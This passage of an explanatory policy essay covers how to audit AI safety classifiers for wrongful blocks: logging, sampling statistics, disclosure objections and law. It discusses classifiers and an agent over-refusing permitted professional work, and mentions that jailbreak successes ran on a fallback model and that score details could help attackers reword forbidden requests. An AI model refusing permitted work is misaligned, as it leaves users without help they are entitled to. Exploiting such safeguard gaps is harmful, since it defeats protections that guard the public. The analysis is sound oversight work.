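For sparse-autoencoder features, the record also needs the dictionary version, the active features and their labels at the time of the decision. Feature 1,203 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 1,203 in the next. Someone may also relabel a feature from "pathogen" to "laboratory work" without changing any decision, and an auditor who read only the new label would misunderstand the earlier blocks.

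Saving the activations would be impractical. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 entries, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry. A request of 10,000 tokens would need about 82 megabytes for one layer and 2.6 gigabytes for all 32. If the provider keeps the text and the version numbers instead, it can recompute the activations when an auditor asks. The recomputed values may have tiny rounding differences, but these could change the classifier's decision only when a score is very close to the threshold.

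With these records, an auditor can tell whether a classifier has become more accurate or the provider has loosened its threshold. Suppose a harmless question scored 0.30 in June, when the threshold was 0.25, and gets an answer in August. If it still scores 0.30 and the threshold is now 0.35, the provider has accepted more risk. If the threshold is still 0.25 and the question now scores 0.10, the classifier has improved, at least for this question. To find out which explanation is generally right, the auditor could run a fixed set of permitted and forbidden requests through both versions.

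An audit of steering also needs the direction, layer, strength, trigger and how long the steering stays on once triggered. The provider should force steering on for a set of permitted tasks and report how much accuracy falls, because an average over all traffic hides the loss on those tasks. OpenAI does a similar check for cybersecurity, without steering, to see whether Astra's safeguards stop the model from doing defensive work. It reports that giving approved organizations looser safeguards raised the completion rate to 100% on tasks that involve finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities.

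An audit would also need to test the fallback model, since a false positive moves the user to another model with its own weaknesses. According to paddo, Anthropic found in its attack tests on Fable 5.1 that every successful break ran on the fallback model.

### A sampling plan

Suppose a provider claims that its system blocks fewer than 0.1% of clinicians' permitted requests. If an auditor sends about 3,000 such requests and the system blocks none of them, the result supports the claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

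Good classifiers will often fail this test. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a mistake. The auditor can allow some mistakes, but then needs a larger sample for the same confidence.

| Wrongful blocks allowed | Permitted requests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
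|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | Over 99% |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop after a lucky run or extend an unlucky one until it passes.

A result for clinicians doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly flags malware analysts, so the auditor has to repeat the test for every group. Covering five professions in seven languages would take 35 samples of 3,000, or 105,000 requests. The auditor could instead use 3,000 requests per profession, spread evenly over the languages. The 15,000 requests would then include about 2,140 in each language, and finding no false positives would put an upper bound of 0.14% on the error rate in each language. This smaller test wouldn't reveal a problem that affects only toxicologists writing in Hindi, for example.

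Running 15,000 requests, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would cost $420 at the prices given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Confirming that each request is permitted would cost much more, because it would take an expert 750 hours at three minutes per request.

The labels have to be extremely accurate, because the test has to detect an error rate of one in a thousand. If 0.2% of the requests labelled as permitted in a sample of 3,000 are actually forbidden, a perfect classifier would block those six requests and fail the test. Experts should therefore recheck the label of every blocked request, with unblocked requests mixed in so that they don't know which were blocked.

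Similar requests also provide less evidence than independent ones. A common adjustment multiplies the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of requests from each person or template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten requests per toxicologist and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the auditor needs about 8,400 requests instead of 3,000. For agents, the natural unit is a whole session, because LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 often refused only after it had begun an analysis. Testing 3,000 long sessions would cost far more than $420.

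The choice of account can also distort an audit's results. Thousands of questions about toxins from one new account look suspicious, and both OpenAI and Anthropic consider who is asking. The auditor would need accounts that the provider treats like those of ordinary customers, which is hard to confirm from outside.

An auditor with access to the provider's logs can avoid most of this work. For example, clinicians might send a million requests in a month, of which the system blocks 2,000. If reviewers read a random 400 of those blocks and find that 100 were wrong, they can estimate that about 500 blocks were wrong in total. That is 0.05% of all requests, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.04% to 0.06%, which is more precise than the estimate from sending 17,000 requests.

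The auditor also needs a way to check that the log of blocks is complete and unaltered. Before the auditor draws the sample, the provider could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log afterwards. To check for missing blocks, the auditor could use ordinary accounts to send requests that the system is sure to block, then look for them in the log.

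### Objections to disclosure

A provider can reasonably worry that publishing evidence will help attackers. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, and says the full version includes details that attackers might use. Some of the evidence in the table is sensitive because it would show attackers how to reword a forbidden request. This includes examples of allowed requests that score just below the threshold and a list of the features that contribute most to a block.

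Rates are much less useful to an attacker. Knowing that a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of clinicians' questions doesn't help anyone get a nerve agent recipe. The value of a threshold doesn't help by itself either, because users can't see their scores. A dated change log might tell attackers when to try again, but they can also find changes by testing, as SecureBio did when it noticed the change to Opus 5.5 within a week using a few hundred prompts. A provider that was still worried could publish the entry a month late.

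Providers can share sensitive evidence with auditors in confidence. OpenAI shared detailed threat scenarios with selected outsiders and gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards. A list of wrongly blocked homework questions is much less dangerous than that model, so security isn't a good reason to withhold the list from the same kind of tester.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a blocked request may contain a patient's history or unpublished research that its author didn't expect an auditor to read. The provider can remove names and addresses, limit the sample to a few hundred requests, and have reviewers work on its own machines. But it can't remove the name of a pathogen, because that may be what triggered the block. The sample would also leave out customers whose contracts forbid storing their data, and these may include the hospitals for which the classifier's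 error rate matters most. Clinicians would have to write test requests to fill that gap.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets such as a probe's weights or training data, but an auditor can measure false positives without them. The auditor needs only version numbers, scores, decisions and the ability to rerun a request, and none of the data has to leave the provider's machines.

When an auditor's access is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor. SecureBio kept control over its methods and published a summary and a full technical report, which helps. But a company that invites a tester can decline to invite it again. A legal right of access would make auditors more independent. Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need, which the auditors must keep confidential.

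### Disclosure law

The same Act already requires some online services to publish something close to a false-positive rate. This requirement probably doesn't cover chatbots, for the same reason that the Act's complaint rules probably don't. Article 15 requires online services that moderate content automatically to report indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language. Similar reporting for Fable would fill two of the biggest gaps in the public evidence.

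Laws written for advanced AI mainly address its dangers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to describing their safeguards to the EU's AI Office and making them robust against attack. The code doesn't limit how many permitted requests those safeguards may block.

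California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must include the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A developer could probably meet the requirement on restrictions with a paragraph like the one that disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The law doesn't require developers to publish a flag rate or a false-positive rate.

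SB 53 offers a useful model for handling secrets. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A false claim about how rarely a classifier blocks harmless work would usually fall outside that ban, so only the general rules against deceiving customers would apply. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to report wrongful blocks.
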